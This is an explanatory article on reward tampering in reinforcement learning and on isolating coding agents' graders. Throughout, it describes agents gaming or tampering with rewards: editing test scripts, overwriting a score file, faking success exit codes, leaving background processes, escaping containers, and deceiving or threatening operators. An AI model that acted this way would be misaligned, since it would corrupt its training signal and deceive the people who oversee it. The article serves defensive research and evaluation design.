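# Isolating an AI agent's reward computation and combining isolation with learned overseers

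## How an agent's reward is computed and where the agent can interfere

In reinforcement learning, an AI system attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt with a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The grader may be a program, a trained model or a person. A system that can interfere with the grader can raise its score without doing the task any better. Researchers call such interference reward tampering. Two defences date from 2016. Isolation prevents the system from altering the reward computation except through the work it submits. A learned overseer is a second trained model that scores the work or checks it for cheating.

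The agent is the AI system in training, and its environment is whatever it acts on. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda written mostly at DeepMind, describes their interaction as a sequence of steps. At each step the agent takes an action, such as a keystroke, and gets back an observation, such as a camera image. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. In a language model, the policy is the neural network itself, and the network's weights (its numerical parameters) determine the probabilities. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the first instruction to the final score.

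After a rollout, training changes the weights. In the most common family of methods, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, a positive score makes the actions in the rollout more likely and a negative score makes them less likely. Rewards for coding tasks are usually just 0 or 1, so trainers run the same task several times and compare the results. *One to More, More to One* (2026), on the training of coding agents, scores each of $G$ rollouts by subtracting the average reward of the others:

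$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

With eight rollouts and a single success, the success gets a score of 1 and each failure gets −1/7. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every score is zero and the policy learns nothing from the comparison. The scores depend only on the rewards, so if seven honest attempts at a hard task fail and the eighth gets a reward of 1 by cheating, the cheating rollout still scores 1 and the update makes that cheating more likely. One accidental cheat during training is enough to start this, even if the agent never planned to cheat.

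### One coding task from start to finish

Suppose the task is based on a user's complaint that a Python date library rejects 29 February 2024. The agent gets the complaint, a copy of the library's code, and tools for reading and editing files and running commands. It works in a container, which is a type of sandbox. A sandbox is a restricted computing environment that limits what a program can read, write and contact. The agent cannot see the tests that will decide its reward, so they are called hidden tests.

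The tests usually come from repairs that human programmers made long ago. *One to More, More to One* draws about 32,000 candidate tasks from public code repositories, each with the original programmers' fix. Its pipeline runs the tests before and after applying that fix. It keeps tests that fail before and pass after, which show whether a repair has removed the bug, and tests that pass both times, which show whether the repair has broken something else.

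When the agent stops, the grader (which many papers call the verifier) computes the reward. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, describes a typical procedure. The surrounding software discards the agent's changes to test files, puts the hidden tests in place and runs them. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

In Harbor, a framework for packaging and running such tasks, a task consists of an instruction, an environment and a test script, which must write a numerical reward to a file. The sample script in Harbor's *Task Structure* is a few lines long. It runs the tests, checks the exit code (a number every program returns when it ends, with zero meaning success) and writes a single character, 1 or 0, to a text file called reward.txt.

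According to the *TRL documentation*, Hugging Face's TRL training library runs the Harbor grader once after each rollout and uses the result as the reward. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a training system for coding agents, puts finished rollouts and their rewards into a data buffer. The trainer computes new weights from them, and the servers that run the agent load those weights for the next round. None of these steps requires a person to look at the repaired code. *Dockerless* (2026) timed 7,680 rollouts and found that the agent took 2,308 seconds on average, about 38 minutes, while grading added between 41 and 180 seconds depending on the method. The policy learns from each rollout only through the reward this short step produces, and Du and colleagues write that the learning signal is "only as trustworthy as the sandbox and the verifier".

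### Gaming the reward and tampering with it

The designers of the date task want a library that handles leap years, but the system rewards a 1 in reward.txt. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes more generally between the intended reward, which the designers want to give, and the implemented reward, which the running system gives. Reward hacking, which comes in two forms, is getting the implemented reward without doing the intended task.

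In reward gaming, the agent exploits a flaw in what the reward function rewards, while the computation runs as its designers built it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a boat-racing game in which the agent earned points for hitting green blocks along the course. The agent learned to go in circles, hitting the same blocks, and never finished the race, though the score counter worked correctly. The same thing happens in the date library if the hidden tests try only 29 February 2024 and the agent adds a line that accepts that one date. The tests pass and the script writes a 1, but the library still rejects 29 February 2028.

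In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that computes, stores or updates the reward. Here, the agent would edit the test script so that it writes a 1 regardless of the test results. The reward would then have no connection with leap years.

Researchers use these terms inconsistently. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists reward gaming, specification gaming and reward tampering among terms that other researchers use as synonyms or near-synonyms, although its own classification puts test rewriting and tampering in a separate "environment-level" class. Everitt and colleagues do not count gaming as tampering, and their causal model of the problem depends on this distinction.

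*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists modifying or deleting tests, writing special cases for test inputs, and exiting early with a success status as known ways for coding agents to hack their reward. Special-casing is gaming. The other two are tampering, because modifying the tests changes the reward computation and a false success status feeds it false information. The paper itself studies a different hack. A carelessly prepared repository may still contain its later history, including the human fix, and the agent can copy that fix. Copying is gaming because it leaves the computation unchanged, but an exact reward function might not catch it, since the copied fix is correct.

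Whether an edit amounts to tampering can also depend on grading steps the agent never sees. *FrogNano* points out that if the grader overwrites a test file, the agent's edits to that file cannot change the score and at most show intent. Edits to a test file that the grader leaves in place can change the score.

### Four points of interference

Leike and colleagues name four parts of the reward process that an agent might interfere with: the feedback that trains a reward model, the observation the reward model reads, the code that implements it, and the machine register that holds the resulting value. They take the scheme from Everitt and Hutter's *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (2018), which collects examples for each part and labels most of them hypothetical and the rest real.

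Feedback matters when the grader is itself a trained model. A reward model $r$ learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. In the standard formula, the probability that a person prefers response $a$ to response $b$ is $\sigma(r(a) - r(b))$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and training adjusts $r$ until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. Anyone who can add choices to the record can therefore change $r$. Everitt and Hutter imagine a city whose managing AI learns the residents' wishes through a web form. The AI finds that it can fill in the form itself, approves all its own actions, and soon drowns out the residents. The date task has no reward model, but its designers could add one that rates how readable a repair is and is trained on human reviewers' ratings. If they did, an agent with write access to the ratings file could add favorable ratings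 of its own repairs, much as the city's AI approved its own actions.

In input tampering, the agent falsifies the observation that a sound reward function receives. In one of Everitt and Hutter's hypothetical cases, a surveillance system rewarded for low crime short-circuits its cameras so they show no crime. Krakovna and colleagues describe a milder, real case. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, and the human evaluator took this for a grasp. This case is close to gaming, since the camera worked and only the view was misleading. In the date task, the grader's observation includes the exit code. If the agent's code ends the test run early with an exit code of zero, the script counts the tests as passed even though they never ran.

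Everitt and Hutter give the example of a machine that interferes with the code that computes its reward. The machine receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and designs its own update, which always gives the maximum reward. Leike and colleagues mention the video game Super Mario World, where certain sequences of moves make the console execute arbitrary code. An agent could in theory use such moves to program a higher score from inside the game. In the date task, the test script and the test files correspond to the code that computes the reward.

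The last place an agent can interfere is the stored reward value. Everitt and Hutter describe an automated system administrator that finds a variable in memory that tracks its reward almost perfectly, and changes it. They also describe a robot that presses a reward button on its head by banging it against a wall. In the date task, the stored value is the character in reward.txt. A process that can write to that file after the script has finished can change a 0 to a 1 without changing any tests.

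In 2018 Leike and colleagues called the existing examples of tampering "somewhat contrived" and left open whether good software design would keep it from becoming a practical problem. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a later experiment by Denison and colleagues (2024), who trained language models on a series of tasks that were easier and easier to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to. They did so in under one percent of attempts, but further training against gaming did not remove the behaviour. The review fairly objects that such a curriculum may not arise in normal training. The objection is now weaker for coding agents, because Wang and colleagues already treat rewriting tests as a typical pattern.

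### Why tampering needs a different remedy

Gaming is in principle a problem of accuracy, because the agent's reward still passes through the reward function, so a better function gives a better result. Adding hidden tests for 2028, 2000 and 1900 (which was not a leap year) stops the one-line trick in the date library from working. Leike and colleagues agree, but concede that the practical difficulty may be the greatest weakness of learned reward functions. They reproduce an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues on Atari games, in which a fresh agent trained against a frozen reward model. The reward model's score kept rising while the actual game score collapsed.

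An accurate reward function does not prevent tampering, because tampering bypasses or replaces it. If an agent changes the scoring script so that it always writes a 1, better tests won't change the reward. Designers also can't solve this by having the reward function punish tampering because, as Everitt and Hutter observe, the tampered reward overrides the punishment. For this reason, Leike and colleagues suggest that designers may have to strengthen the integrity of the software and hardware that run the reward model, and of the feedback that trains it. Integrity here means, as in computer security, that nobody can alter them without permission. Designers enforce it with file permissions and separate machines, which protect a bad reward function as effectively as a good one.

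A sandbox does not provide this integrity by itself. Krakovna and colleagues note that designers commonly assume an agent's actions cannot affect its task specification. They accept this assumption for an agent in a sandboxed simulator but reject it for one in the real world, where every specification has a physical form, whether a function on a computer or preferences in somebody's head. A coding agent falls between these cases. Its container shields the outside world from it, but in Harbor's basic layout, the test script runs and the reward file is stored in the same environment where the agent has been working. The task's author can give the agent and the grader separate user accounts, in which case the reward's protection depends on how well those accounts are isolated from each other.

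### Two proposals from 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes both defences in a few lines each. It contrasts the theory of reinforcement learning, in which the reward simply comes from the environment, with real systems, in which some sensor or set of transistors has to compute it. An agent with a wide enough range of actions could reach that hardware. For example, an agent playing a board game could tamper with the sensor that counts the score. Amodei, Olah and colleagues thought this form of reward hacking was especially difficult to avoid, and offered ten preliminary ideas against reward hacking in general.

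Under "careful engineering", "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" recommends formal verification and practical testing for parts of the system, and says a computer-security sandbox could isolate the agent from its reward signal. It cautions that, as with any software, these measures can't be expected to catch every bug. It suggests that it might still be possible to build a small, highly reliable core agent that would keep the rest of the system's behaviour reasonable.

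The other proposal, "adversarial reward functions", addresses the problem that a potentially powerful agent will exploit any fault in its reward function, while the function is static and cannot respond. Amodei and colleagues suggest making the reward function an agent too, one that explores the environment for situations that the first agent rates highly and a human rates poorly. They compare this to generative adversarial networks, a technique that trains two neural networks against each other. Most current learned overseers are more modest, but they also use one trained system to check another.

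The proposal also requires the checking agent to be more powerful than the agent it checks, "in a somewhat subtle sense" that Amodei and colleagues do not define. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. If so, a checker could be weaker overall and still be good enough at checking. But according to Everitt and Hutter, an agent that improves itself will probably not improve its reward predictor as well, and may eventually outsmart it. A weaker checker seems sufficient for the date library, since checking a leap-year rule against a calendar takes less skill than finding the bug. It is much less clear that one would be sufficient for a change of several thousand lines in which the agent has hidden a shortcut.

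Isolation and learned overseers cannot replace each other. A learned overseer is a program with weights and a stored output, so it needs protection from tampering as much as a test script does. Sandboxing, in turn, does not make a poor test suite any better. Any defence of the reward therefore has to address both whether the agent can alter the computation and whether the unaltered computation is right.

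## What isolation guarantees in theory

Standard mathematical models of reinforcement learning assume that the agent's actions cannot change the reward function. This rules out tampering by definition, so these models cannot be used to study what isolation prevents. Everitt and colleagues therefore use a model in which the reward function has settings that the agent's actions may change.

### A reward function that can change

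At each time step $t$, the world is in a state $S_t$, the agent takes an action $A_t$, and the system gives the reward

$$R_t = R(S_t; \Theta_t)$$

The symbol $\Theta_t$ stands for the current settings of the implemented reward function. In the date-library task, $S_t$ would include the repaired code, and $\Theta_t$ would include the test script and the hidden tests. The intended reward is $R(S_t; \Theta_*)$, where $\Theta_*$ stands for the settings the designers want. The settings at the next step can depend on the current settings, the intended settings, the state and the agent's action. This lets the model represent both tampering and legitimate updates, such as a designer correcting a faulty test.

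Everitt and colleagues draw the model as a causal influence diagram, a graph in which an arrow between two variables means that the first may directly affect the second. An action can affect a later reward through two kinds of path. The agent can change the world, and the reward function then scores the result ($A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$), which is how the designers want it to earn reward. The agent can also change the reward function ($A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$).

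A missing arrow rules out an effect, however capable the agent is, while an arrow shows only that the effect is possible. Everitt and colleagues define an agent as having an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise its observed reward. Tampering with $\Theta$ therefore cannot be an instrumental goal if no path of arrows leads from the agent's actions to $\Theta$.

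Even without a direct arrow from action to settings, an agent can affect later settings by changing the state they depend on, along the route $A_1 \to S_2 \to \Theta_3 \to R_3$. For example, it might mislead the person who maintains the tests, or leave a program running that edits the test script after the agent has stopped. Full isolation removes these indirect routes too.

Taken literally, this would also forbid some useful corrections. A designer who sees the agent cheat and then fixes the test has let the agent's behaviour affect $\Theta$. To allow such corrections, Everitt and colleagues have the designers state the conditions under which they expect the implemented reward to match the intended one, for example that the agent does not edit the source code. Influence on $\Theta$ counts as tampering if it breaks those conditions. Isolation then means that no series of actions can break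 the conditions the designers listed, and it does not cover any they missed.

Input tampering has a similar structure. The reward function receives an observation $O_t = O(S_t; \Theta^O_t)$ instead of the state itself, and the agent changes $\Theta^O$, the relationship between the world and the observation. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, the agent in effect tapes pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. The relationship between the world and the observation is harder to isolate than a reward function. Designers can lock a test script because it is a file. They can't lock the relationship between a repaired library and the exit code the grader reads in the same way, because it isn't a file and the agent's legitimate work has to pass through it.

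### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the model with an agent that moves around a small grid and pushes objects into a goal area. The grid contains one diamond and two rocks, and the reward at each step is

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area})$$

Each setting is either +1 or −1. The designers want diamonds and no rocks, so the intended settings are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the system starts with these reversed. One square on the grid represents the user, who corrects both settings when the agent steps there. Each setting also has its own square, which flips it.

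An agent that maximises its observed reward makes both settings +1 and pushes everything into the goal area. It then observes a reward of 1 + 2 = 3 at every step, while the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1. The 2019 DeepMind post *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter) reports that a standard agent quickly learned to tamper in a similar grid, where it could push the word that named the rewarded object.

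What isolation changes depends on the settings it protects:

| Situation | Diamond setting | Rock setting | Best plan for the agent | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can change the settings | +1 | +1 | Collect everything | 3 | −1 |
| Isolation protects the faulty starting settings | −1 | +1 | Collect both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Isolation protects the intended settings | +1 | −1 | Collect the diamond | 1 | 1 |

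With isolation and the intended settings, the agent's best plan is to do the intended task. With the faulty settings, isolation gives a worse result than tampering did, because the agent now collects only rocks.

The faulty settings can also survive if the designers only fence off the two flipping squares. The agent can still walk around the user to avoid the correction, and so observe a reward of 2 per step instead of 1. To isolate the reward, the designers must also make the correction happen whether or not the agent passes the user. The equivalent mistake in the date task would be to protect the test script but let the agent block an update to it.

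### Corrupted feedback

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, a paper on a simulated 3D world in which movable blocks store the reward, describe the same problem in more general terms. At each step the agent may send a query $K_t$ to whatever provides its feedback. The provider computes the true feedback $D_{t+1}$ from the state and the query, but a corruption function $c$ may alter it before it reaches the agent:

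$$\text{feedback received} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1})$$

In the date task, the query would be the request to grade a repair, $D$ would be the result that the hidden tests should give, and $c$ would be everything that might alter that result before it reaches the training algorithm. Under isolation, $c(s, k, d) = d$ in every state the agent can reach, so the true feedback always arrives unchanged. Kumar and colleagues call this the secure feedback assumption. They distinguish it from the assumption of accurate feedback, under which the true feedback also represents what the designers want. In the faulty settings of the grid world, feedback is secure but inaccurate.

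In this model, Kumar and colleagues treat rewriting the reward function and altering its output at every step as equivalent if the agent observes the same feedback in both cases. The model leaves out input tampering because it assumes that the provider sees the state correctly. A grader that faithfully reports a false exit code satisfies $c(s, k, d) = d$ but still gives the wrong reward.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove that an agent with insecure feedback cannot learn which rewards to distrust if any corruption could occur. Their example is a household robot whose reward sensor may short-circuit in the shower. The robot observes a reward of 1 per step in the shower and 0.2 per step when it bakes cakes in the kitchen. Both rewards may be true, or the corruption may turn every true reward $x$ into $1 - x$, in which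 case the shower is worth 0 and the kitchen 0.8. The robot would observe the same rewards in either case, so it can never learn from experience which is true.

Over 100 steps, a robot that always showers does as well as possible under the first explanation and loses 80 under the second. The reverse is true for a robot that always bakes. A robot that divides its time equally between the two loses 40 under either explanation, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss.

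The general proof pairs every environment with a mirror image of this kind. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a policy that earns a true total reward of $G$ over $t$ steps in one environment earns $t - G$ in its mirror image. Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can earn in the first environment. The policy falls short of the best possible total by $M - G$ there and by $G - m$ in the mirror image. These shortfalls add up to $M - m$, so at least one is $(M - m)/2$ or more. So even the best policy's worst-case shortfall is at least half that of the worst policy.

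The designers therefore have to supply some trustworthy reward from outside. In 2017, Everitt and colleagues proved their positive results under an assumption that allows for a set of safe states, where observed and true reward agree, and limits how many other states can be corrupt. They suggest that a state might be safe because the agent is back in the laboratory. Isolation can make states safe from tampering but not from gaming, which the 2017 model also counts as corruption.

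### The sealed room

Isolation can also protect the outside world from an agent that would seize control of it to secure its own reward. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) design an idealised agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), that has no reason to do this. A myopic agent considers only rewards in the near future.

The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It acts by displaying text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps get a reward of zero. The agent chooses its actions to maximise only the expected total reward of the current episode.

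While the door is closed, the agent cannot affect the outside world. Once it opens, the operator may leave and act on the agent's ideas, but by then the agent has already received all the rewards it was maximising. Power over the outside world therefore cannot increase those rewards. In the causal diagram, paths lead from the agent's actions to the outside world, but none leads from there back to a reward in the same episode.

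Cohen and colleagues point out a gap in this argument. The agent has to learn how its rewards arise, and its experience fits equally well with the reward being the number the operator types or the number the computer stores. If the reward is the stored number, the agent might gain by tricking the operator so that, after leaving the room, the operator starts a process that ends with someone altering the computer's memory.

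To close the gap, Cohen and colleagues make the agent favour models of the world that use little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that needs $\ell$ memory cells for this gets a prior probability proportional to $\beta^\ell$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. For $\beta = 0.1$, ten extra cells make a model ten billion times less probable at the start. Tracking the outside world during the episode should take extra memory, so the agent should come to prefer a model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens. They prove that, as $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that the agent eventually uses only models in which its actions cannot affect its current rewards through the outside world.

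The result depends on several assumptions:

- The true model of the world is among those the agent considers. Cohen and colleagues suggest including every computable model, which makes the algorithm impossible to run in practice.
- Any sufficiently accurate model in which current rewards depend on the agent's effects outside the room needs more memory than the true model. The evidence for this is thin. Across ten simulated control tasks, successful agents tended to use larger neural networks when the environment had more dimensions.
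- Nobody has tampered with the computer that runs the algorithm.
- No information leaves the room while the door is closed. Cohen and colleagues sketch a glass chamber inside two concrete shells, with near-vacuum between the layers, a metal cage against radio signals, and explosives that destroy everything if a seal breaks.

The proof shows that an agent with a secure computer and a sealed room eventually has nothing to gain outside. It assumes that the computer has not been tampered with, so it does not show that the reward is safe from tampering. The theorem also gives no number of episodes, so "eventually" could be a long time. For the early period, Cohen and colleagues argue only informally that the agent will learn that opening the door ends its rewards well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

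The agent can still influence the operator. An agent that wants a high rating has a reason to give convincing answers, which need to be correct only as far as the operator can tell. It could even threaten to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. They consider deception a tolerable failure because people can discover it and try again. This position is reasonable if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, but much weaker if the aim is to protect the reward, because the operator's judgement is part of $\Theta$ and the agent spends every episode trying to influence it.

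### Whether isolation can withstand more capable agents

In their 2019 post, Everitt and colleagues argue that isolating or encrypting the reward function will probably stop working eventually as agents improve, because "a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most defenses". They prefer to change what the agent maximises, for example through current-reward optimisation, in which the agent judges its plans by its present reward function. Decoupled approval, another proposal of this kind, collects feedback on hypothetical actions.

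The post does not argue the objection in detail, but Kumar and colleagues give some reasons for it. A more capable agent can tamper more easily and is more likely to recognise that tampering would increase its reward. The size of its actions also matters, because if one high-level instruction sets off a long series of smaller steps, a single choice may be enough to carry out a complicated form of tampering. One example is a coding agent that can write and run a whole program with one command.

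*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would have a motive to tamper with its reward. A reward is meant to indicate that something in the world is good, but the agent may conclude that receiving the reward is itself the good thing, and no observation can refute this.

In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with an imaginary box that displays a number for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. To test whether its reward depends on the box's number or on what the camera sees, the agent can put paper with a different number in front of the lens. The reward matches the number on the paper, and from then on the agent gets the most reward by controlling what the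 camera sees, permanently if it can.

Cohen lists six assumptions behind this conclusion. The agent forms hypotheses about its reward at least as well as people do, plans rationally under uncertainty, does not start out heavily biased against the camera hypothesis, and can test that hypothesis without giving up much. Some available plan would give it lasting control of the reward, and it can beat the people who try to stop it. He thinks a chess program would fail the third assumption, because "winning gives reward" is so much simpler than any theory about the computer that keeps score. An agent that works with computers all day already needs a detailed model of them, so the hypothesis about the scoring machinery adds little complexity.

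Isolation therefore leaves the motive for tampering in place. Under perfect isolation the agent has no instrumental goal to tamper, but only because an instrumental goal is defined as one the agent is able to pursue. Its objective still ranks an observed reward of 3 in the grid world above a reward of 1. The agent would have an incentive to exploit any gap in the isolation, so the protection depends entirely on the boundary.

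If an agent exploits a flaw in the boundary in one rollout out of a million, the chance of at least one success over a million rollouts is about 63 percent, and training reinforces any exploit that succeeds. A more capable agent finds the flaw sooner. If the boundary has no flaw that the agent could reach, the chance stays at zero however capable the agent becomes.

The objection therefore depends on whether designers can build such a boundary, which varies with the task. Kumar and colleagues consider the reward secure in many current systems, such as simulators that keep the reward channel separate from the simulated world, and robots that work far from the machines that calculate their rewards. They expect securing it to be much harder when the agent has to interact with whatever produces its feedback, especially human supervisors. For example, a personal assistant has to talk to the person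 who rates it, while a robot that moves boxes can work without doing so.

When the interviewer suggests tamper-proof wires and a Faraday cage, Cohen replies that his argument already assumes tampering is very hard, since the agent would have to take over the world to do it. This seems right for an agent with unlimited time, because a cage doesn't protect the wire from people who can open the cage. But Cohen also thinks designers could probably build a room from which no agent, however capable, could take over the world, provided the operator is inside and the agent cares only about rewards it receives before the door opens.

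The time limit reduces the number of flaws that the boundary must guard against, because an agent that maximises reward only within an episode can benefit only from flaws it can reach and exploit before the episode ends. However, the limit itself needs protection. Cohen gives the example of an agent that plans one hour ahead but could, in an hour and a half, break the clock that ends the hour. Designers should ask how long the agent would need to stop the clock, and include the clock in what they isolate.

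Training a coding agent rollout by rollout resembles this arrangement but does not guarantee a myopic agent. BoMAI maximises the current episode's reward by construction, whereas training only strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, and the resulting policy may pursue something else. The rollouts are also not fully separate when training scores each one against the average of the others. An agent that could sabotage the grading of the other rollouts would raise its own relative score, so designers have to isolate rollouts from one another as well as from the grader.

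Timing also makes isolation harder for a coding agent. In the sealed room, every reward arrives before the agent can affect anything outside. A coding agent's grader runs after the agent's last action, when a process the agent left behind may still be active, so the boundary has to hold until the system has recorded the reward.

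## Moving the grader outside the agent's sandbox

In the weakest arrangement, the agent, the tests and the score file share one container and one user account. An operating system grants access by account, so every process the agent starts has the same rights as the grader. In the date task, the agent can therefore access both the test script and reward.txt. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026), a study of how coding benchmarks separate agent and grader, reports that Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, still runs its tests in the agent's container.

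### What each boundary adds

The smallest improvement is to give the grader its own user account. The operating system then stops the agent's processes from changing the grader's files or the stored score. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, separates agents from scoring code this way in its Task Standard. The protection disappears if the agent has administrator (root) rights, which it may need for tasks such as installing system software.

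A separate container gives the grader its own files, installed programs and list of processes, so nothing the agent installed or left running is there unless someone copies it in. Harbor (2026) added this option in May. The task's author turns it on with one setting and lists the files to copy. But containers on the same machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, and a flaw in the kernel can let a process escape its container. Houlamy and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which agents under evaluation at OpenAI used a publicly known Linux flaw to escape their container and take control of the host machine.

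A virtual machine has its own kernel, running on simulated hardware. To escape, the agent needs a flaw in the layer that simulates the hardware, which is usually much smaller than a full kernel. Agents have found new flaws in that layer too, according to Houlamy and colleagues. A separate host also removes the shared hardware, so the agent can reach the grader only over the network or through the files the system hands over.

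A stronger boundary helps only if the right components are on each side of it. Inspect AI, an evaluation framework, runs its scoring code in a process on the host, outside the sandbox. When the scoring code has to run the agent's program, however, it typically does so in the sandbox where the agent worked. The agent can't reach the stored score, but input tampering remains possible because the tests run among whatever the agent left behind. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training groups of agents that share a sandbox, considers the opposite choice of building and grading everything on the server that manages the environments. This would make tampering inside the sandbox irrelevant, but it would also run the agent's code next to the reference answers, with network access, on a system that every session shares.

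Houlamy and colleagues therefore distinguish the mechanism that enforces a boundary from the policy on what may cross it. The known attacks on graders mostly use access that the benchmark grants, and replacing a container with a virtual machine would not stop them. So a designer who starts from the weakest arrangement gains more by moving the tests out of the agent's container than by putting the whole container in a virtual machine.

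### Least privilege and the trusted part

A good policy gives each part of the system only the access its job requires, which is known as the principle of least privilege. Houlamy and colleagues apply this principle to the program that collects the agent's files in SplitBench, their grading framework. The agent might have designed those files to take over any program that reads them, so SplitBench runs the collecting program without network access and has it execute nothing from the workspace. A separate component then checks the returned files against the folders and size limits that the task allows. An agent that did take over the collecting program could only submit files that it could have written anyway.

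The same principle applies to network access. In SplitBench, a relay outside the sandbox forwards the agent's requests to the language model and adds the access key, so the agent never holds a key it could use elsewhere. Du and colleagues put LEGO-RL's network restrictions in a separate privileged process that the agent cannot modify.

The trusted part of a system is the code whose failure could let an agent forge a reward. *Avalon-M1* gives its agents root access, so it treats everything inside the sandbox as untrusted. Its trusted part consists of the kernel of gVisor (software that stands between sandboxed programs and the machine's real kernel), the environment server, and outside services such as the proxy that filters network traffic.

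The trusted part should be small because every line of it may contain a mistake. Suppose each thousand lines independently has a 2 percent chance of containing a flaw that the agent could exploit. The chance of at least one such flaw is then about 10 percent in 5,000 lines and about 98 percent in 200,000. The lines that read data from the agent need the most attention, since the agent chooses what they receive.

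### Replaying the agent's work in a new sandbox

For repository tasks, *One to More, More to One* describes a procedure that never grades the workspace where the agent worked. The evaluator moves the agent's source changes to a new sandbox in seven steps, each of which blocks a form of interference:

1. The evaluator extracts the source patch, a text that lists the lines the agent added and removed. Running processes, shell settings and programs installed outside the repository are not part of a patch, so they stay behind.
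2. It discards binary changes that it does not support, along with known leftovers of the running system. A compiled file could otherwise bring in behaviour that doesn't appear in the source code.
3. It starts a new sandbox from the task's original image, the stored copy from which the agent's own sandbox also started. Tools and packages that the agent altered therefore can't affect the tests.
4. It resets the repository to the original revision, so that no stray file or edit can enter the grading as part of the starting code.
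5. It applies the cleaned patch and nothing else, which closes every other route from the old workspace to the new one.
6. It adds the hidden tests. The agent has already stopped and can't edit them, and because the patch went in first, it can't overwrite them either.
7. It runs the grader. No process from the rollout is present to interfere with the tests or rewrite the result.

In the date task, the new leap-year rule is copied to the new sandbox as a few lines of text, but a rewritten test runner or a process waiting to change reward.txt is not. The grader still has to run the agent's code, which carries risks that a new sandbox doesn't remove.

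The first step is the most exposed, because the evaluator has to read a workspace that the agent controls. The capture step in *sudo L7* (2026), a test of coding agents on demanding engineering work, does not rely on the repository's own settings for git, the program that tracks changes, because an agent could use them to hide an edit. Inspecting the old sandbox for tampering, instead of replacing it, has a similar weakness. *Avalon-M1* explains that an agent could replace the inspection tools with versions that hide its changes. Comparing the tools' digital fingerprints with known values is unreliable if a program in the same sandbox computes the fingerprints, because the agent could have replaced that program too.

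When a task asks for a data file or a report instead of a source patch, designers need a list of files to transfer. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a system that runs the reference solution in a throwaway sandbox and automatically builds the first version of the list from the files that change. If the list is too broad, the transfer can include altered inputs or programs along with the work.

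Replay belongs to a set of four controls in *One to More, More to One*:

| Risk | Control |
|---|---|
| The task description gives away the fix | Separate the fix from the tests, and reject descriptions that reveal file paths or code from the fix |
| The repository contains its later history | Reset it to the original revision and remove later versions, other branches and links to outside copies |
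| The agent tampers with the tests or the environment | Withhold the tests and replay the source patch in a new sandbox |
| The agent gets the answer from outside | Search the record of its actions for downloads of the repository or the fix, and score confirmed cases as zero |

The paper does not measure how much these controls reduce cheating, separately or together. It also acknowledges that they cannot stop an agent from remembering a fix from its earlier training, or make up for every weak test. The case for replay therefore rests mainly on the reasoning behind its steps. BenchShield, a tool that traces how agents could influence their scores, provides some outside support. According to Houlamy and colleagues, its developers found that a separate grading environment would close most of the routes they modelled on four of seven dimensions of integrity.

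Replay could also reject honest work. SplitBench grades replayed files too, and Houlamy and colleagues found that its verdicts matched those of the original graders on 98.7 percent of 1,374 attempts. In 12 of the 18 disagreements, the agent had changed the test files to suit its own code or had added tests that did not compile. The original grader ran those files, while SplitBench used the benchmark's own. Replay seems to lose little accuracy on tasks whose output is a set of files, and when the verdicts differed, the replayed one was usually more accurate.

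### Returning the score

The grader should send its score to the training algorithm through a channel the agent cannot write to, and the system should read the score only after the agent's processes have ended.

In *sudo L7*, the system takes the grade from the grading program's output and ignores any file that the agent could have modified. It stops leftover processes before grading, after the automatic checks, and after the grader finishes. The repetition makes sense because a check that runs the agent's code lets that code start new processes. Software from Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for training agents, removes the agent's entire sandbox before separate grading begins. This is easier to get right because the system does not have to find every process that might have survived.

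Each score must also reach the right rollout. SplitBench reads each result directly from the environment it started for that test and does the labeling itself, so submitted code can't pass off one test's result as another's. Training systems need the same protection between rollouts.

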